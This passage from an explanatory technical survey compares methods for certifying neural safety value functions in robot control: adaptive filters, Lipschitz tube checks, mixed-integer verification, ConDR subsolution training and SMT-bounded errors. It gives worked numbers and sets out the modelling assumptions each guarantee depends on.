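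The guarantee limits only the average error rate, so errors can still occur close together. The update rule also lets α_t rise above 1. If the critic doesn't overestimate for 1,000 steps, α_t climbs from 0.2 to 10.2, and the filter then adds no margin until at least 230 consecutive errors have occurred. A robot that enters a dangerous area after a long uneventful drive may not have that many steps.

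An error also means a disagreement between the critic and its own training target, not a collision. The paper calls the result a soft guarantee and doesn't certify the fallback policy. In its harder test, a simulated car used camera images to drive towards goals for 1,000 steps per run. The learned value was below the permitted level in 140 steps per run with a fixed threshold and in 20 with the adaptive filter at α = 0.1. The car reached 5.9 goals per run without a filter, 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with the adaptive one. The safety figures come from the learned value, so they don't show how many collisions the filter prevented.

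### Bounding every path from one state

In the 2024 paper that introduced the Lipschitz reach-avoid value, Li and colleagues instead check individual states without random sampling, and the result holds for every permitted disturbance. The learned controller only has to propose a sequence of controls. A poor proposal makes the check fail, but can't make it wrongly succeed.

The check first simulates the learned controller from the measured state, without a disturbance, and records the controls. It then asks how far the real system could stray from this path under the same controls. Let Δ_t be a bound on the distance after t steps. One step of the dynamics multiplies the existing distance by at most L_f, and the disturbance adds at most w. This gives Δ_{t+1} = L_f Δ_t + w, and therefore

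Δ_t = L_f^t Δ_0 + w(1 + L_f + … + L_f^(t−1)).

The first term comes from uncertainty about the starting state, and the second from the disturbance. Their sum is the radius of a tube around the simulated path. For L_f = 1.1, a starting error of 0.05 and w = 0.01, the radius grows as follows.

| Steps | From the starting error | From the disturbance | Tube radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
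| 5 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 15 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 0.87 | 1.64 | 2.52 |

The check succeeds if the whole tube stays out of the failure set until some step when it is entirely inside the target. To test this, the program evaluates the safety margin l and the target function r along the path, and subtracts from each its Lipschitz constant times the tube radius. If the reduced l stays positive up to some step and the reduced r is positive at that step, every state within Δ_0 of the measured one is in the true reach-avoid set.

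With the numbers in the table, a robot would have to be more than half a metre inside its target after 15 steps. After 30 steps, few targets would be large enough. If L_f were 1, the radius after 30 steps would be only 0.35. The check therefore works best for short manoeuvres and for systems whose neighbouring paths separate slowly.

The tube is often wider than necessary because it allows the same drift in every direction. If wind can push a drone only sideways, the tube still extends forwards into an obstacle that the drone can't reach. Li and colleagues therefore offer a second check based on *second-order cone programming*, a type of optimisation that computers can solve reliably.

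The second check describes the possible states at each step by separate upper and lower bounds on each component of the motion. It then searches this set for the lowest value of every target and safety condition. For a round obstacle, for example, it finds the possible state closest to the obstacle's centre. The check succeeds if all the lowest values are positive. It is slower than the first check but usually less conservative. Both ran about ten times a second in the experiments.

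Checking a whole region in advance is much harder than checking a single state. Each check covers a ball around one state, and by volume alone, covering a 12-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes at least 750 billion balls of radius 0.1. In systems with that many dimensions, the method is most useful for checking the robot's current state.

### A drone race and its excluded crashes

The main test was a race in which one small drone had to overtake another and fly through a gate with a radius of 0.3 metres. The two drones had 12 state variables in total. The acceleration of the drone being overtaken could differ from the predicted value by up to 0.1 m/s². In a second test, run only in simulation, one car had to overtake another while a third approached from the opposite direction.

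The table shows how often the learned controller succeeded in simulation against random disturbances.

| Starting states | Drone race (%) | Highway (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive learned value | 88.9 | 99.2 |
| Passed the cone-programming check | 100 | 100 |

In the drone race, the controller failed from 11 per cent of the states that the network marked as successful. It never failed from a state that passed the check. However, two controllers trained with other methods also succeeded from 97 and 99 per cent of the states that passed, which suggests that many of them were easy.

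In the hardware test, the drone overtook its rival from all 50 starting states drawn from the certified set. This count leaves out a few crashes, which Li and colleagues attribute to low batteries and to sunlight interfering with the motion-capture cameras. They don't say how many there were.

The excluded crashes don't contradict the theorem, because a drone with a weak battery no longer follows the assumed dynamics, and a failed camera system no longer reports the state to within the assumed error. But an estimate of how often the drone crashes would have to include these crashes.

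The certificate also applies to the recorded controls, executed in order. If the drone reruns the learned controller at every step, the controller reacts to the disturbance and may output different controls. To keep the guarantee, the drone could store the last certified sequence and follow it whenever a new check fails.

### Proving two conditions for every state

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, obtain a guarantee for a whole set of states without measuring the distance between V̂ and V. For a fixed controller, they prove two conditions:

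- Wherever V̂ is at least zero, l is at least zero.
- Wherever V̂ is at least zero, it is still at least zero after the controller's next step.

If a robot starts in the set where V̂ ≥ 0, the second condition keeps it there at every later step, and the first keeps it out of the failure set. This argument holds even if V̂ is far from V at many states. It also covers the controller the robot uses, so the problem with the rippled function doesn't arise.

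To check the conditions, a program searches for a counterexample, such as a state with V̂ ≥ 0 whose next state has V̂ < 0. The networks use ReLU units, each of which is either on or off. The calculation is linear for any fixed combination of on and off units, so the search becomes a *mixed-integer linear programme*, an optimisation problem with some yes/no variables. If the solver shows that no counterexample exists, the condition holds for the entire state space.

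A network almost never passes the first time. Training uses the discounted safety equation with γ = 0.9, which tends to make the accepted set too large. Yang and colleagues then use a fast gradient-based search to find counterexamples and retrain the network on them. When the search finds no more, they run the full check. If that check finds a new counterexample, they repeat the cycle.

The method succeeded on all nine test systems, which had between two and six state variables. The table shows six of the systems, and its last column gives the share of the controller's safe states that remained in the verified set.

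| System | State variables | Time for the final check (s) | Safe states kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 0.5 | 94 |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 11.6 | 91 |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 4 | 2.9 | 91 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 171.5 | 40 |
| Robot dog | 5 | 311.9 | 87 |
| Robot arm | 6 | 5.5 | 40 |

The last column matters because a network can pass both conditions by returning a negative value everywhere, which leaves the verified set empty. This happened with the robot arm when training lacked a term that draws safe states back into the set. The on/off units also limit network size. Each network for V̂ had only two layers of 32 units. Without a training term that reduces the number of linear pieces, the quadrotor check exceeded the two-hour limit.

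For the robot dog, Yang and colleagues compared their verified network with an unverified one from earlier work. They chose a starting state from which the controller violated the safety constraint. The unverified network gave that state a safe value, and its output changed sign only later along the path. The verified network classified the starting state as unsafe.

The proof applies to a model with no disturbances. For systems with nonlinear dynamics, that model is a neural network, and Yang and colleagues leave handling its error to future work. In principle, a stricter second condition could cover the error. If the model's prediction is off by at most e and V̂ has Lipschitz constant L, requiring V̂ ≥ Le at the predicted next state ensures V̂ ≥ 0 at the actual next state. The same change would cover a bounded disturbance, but the verified set would probably shrink.

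Proofs of this kind are also possible when V is not a neural network. The grid method of Tabbara and colleagues, described in the section on exact discounting, handles up to five state variables. It simulates one step from the centre of each grid cell and enlarges the result by L_f times the cell's radius, so that it contains every possible next state from that cell. So far, formally verified networks have handled problems barely larger than a grid can.

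### Training for errors on the safe side

Ordinary training on the equation penalises overestimates and underestimates equally. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, a paper from November 2026, instead train the network to stay below V. Their target is a *subsolution*, a function that satisfies two conditions at every state and time:

- V̂ ≤ l.
- ∂V̂/∂t + H(x, ∇V̂) ≥ 0.

The second expression is the rate at which V̂ changes when the controller uses the gradient of V̂ to choose its actions and the disturbance is the worst case. If this rate is never negative, V̂ can't decrease along the path. A system that starts with V̂ above zero therefore keeps it above zero until the end of the horizon, and since l is at least V̂, the system doesn't fail in that time. So V̂ is at most V, and the network's controller is safe from every state where V̂ is positive, provided it can react continuously.

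The first condition is easy to build in. Givens and colleagues write V̂ as l minus the product of the remaining time and a positive network output, so V̂ never exceeds l and equals l at the end of the horizon.

The second condition depends on training. The loss penalises the network wherever the rate is below a small positive number ε, so missing this target by less than ε is harmless. The largest function that fully meets the target would be at most ετ below V with τ seconds left. For ε = 0.02 and a one-second horizon, little of the safe set would be lost.

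The margin can also absorb errors in the dynamics, as long as they change H by no more than ε. In simulations of two aircraft, Givens and colleagues made the pursuer faster and the evader slower than in the model. Collision rates stayed about the same until the relative change in speed reached roughly ε, then rose.

A second part of the loss keeps the network from satisfying the conditions by classifying every state as unsafe. When Givens and colleagues removed it and set ε to zero, the network classified every state as unsafe, so its controller flew the aircraft all the time. The aircraft collided in 35 per cent of runs, compared with 18 per cent without a filter. The guarantee covers only states with a positive V̂, so it covered no states for this network.

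### When the condition holds only at sampled points

A trained network usually violates the second condition somewhere. If V̂ falls no faster than δ per second anywhere, it falls by at most δT over a horizon of T seconds, so every state with V̂ above δT is still safe. As with ε, it is hard to find a δ that holds everywhere.

Givens and colleagues estimated δ from 200,000 random points. They chose the value at rank 198,137, which gives 99.9 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of points have a violation no larger than δ. They acknowledged that this isn't a formal certificate. V̂ could fall much faster at the remaining 1 per cent of points, and the controller may steer the system to them, as it steered the robot on the conveyor belt to the centre line.

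The tests show a clear improvement but not complete safety. The next table gives collision rates in simulation with a switching filter. The DeepReach version has the built-in boundary condition from the section on training. In the first two rows, every starting state was safe according to a grid solution, and a learned adversary controlled the pursuer. The last two rows had no adversary, and a collision may have been unavoidable from some starting states.

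| Problem | State variables | No filter (%) | DeepReach (%) | ConDR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, relative position | 3 | 21.5 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Two aircraft, separate positions | 6 | 16.0 | 9.8 | 7.8 |
| Three vehicles | 9 | 15.5 | 12.6 | 4.2 |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 8.5 | 8.1 | 5.2 |

The first two rows describe the same game in different coordinates. With six variables, the ConDR network misclassified only 0.06 per cent of unsafe states as safe, yet 7.8 per cent of runs that started from safe states ended in a collision. Again, a low error rate over the whole state space was a poor guide to performance in use.

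Raising DeepReach's threshold could also achieve part of ConDR's advantage. On the three-variable problem, DeepReach had no collisions once the threshold was at least 0.03, but its filter then intervened at least 60 per cent more often than ConDR's. When Givens and colleagues chose thresholds so that both methods missed the same share of unsafe states, ConDR's unsafe set was only about 2 to 3 per cent smaller with three variables, and the sizes differed by less than half a per cent with six.

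Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, bound the violation over the whole domain instead of at sampled points. They use *satisfiability modulo theories* solvers, programs that either find values satisfying a set of mathematical conditions or prove that none exist. The solver searches for a state where the violation exceeds a chosen limit. If it finds one, they retrain the network on that state. If it proves none exists, the limit holds everywhere and bounds the error in V̂. Combining such a proof with ConDR's training would provide the δ that Givens and colleagues can only estimate.

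### What every guarantee takes as given

All of these methods check a network against a mathematical description of the robot and its task. If the description is wrong, the robot can fail even when the guarantee is correct.

The first part of the description is the dynamics. If a simulator assumes dry-road braking for the car on the wet road, the simulated car can stop in time while the real one hits the wall. More simulations don't help because they all contain the same error, as does a formal proof based on the same model. The adaptive filter uses real observations and can respond to the change, but only after the critic's output differs from its target.

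The second is the limit on the disturbance. The sampling tests and Yang et al.'s proof assume no disturbance. Li et al. and Givens et al. allow for one but have to choose its maximum size. If the disturbance in the tube example were twice as strong as assumed, the radius after 15 steps would be 0.84 instead of 0.53, and the system could leave the tube that passed the check.

Third, most of the proofs assume that sensing gives the controller the exact state, while Li and colleagues' check tolerates an error up to the starting radius. If a robot relies on cameras, a proof about its latent state doesn't cover obstacles that the encoder leaves out, such as the block in the maze.

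The last is the failure set, which every method defines by the margin l. If a learned margin is positive for some spilled bags, the sampling test counts those spills as successful runs, and a formal proof does not rule them out.
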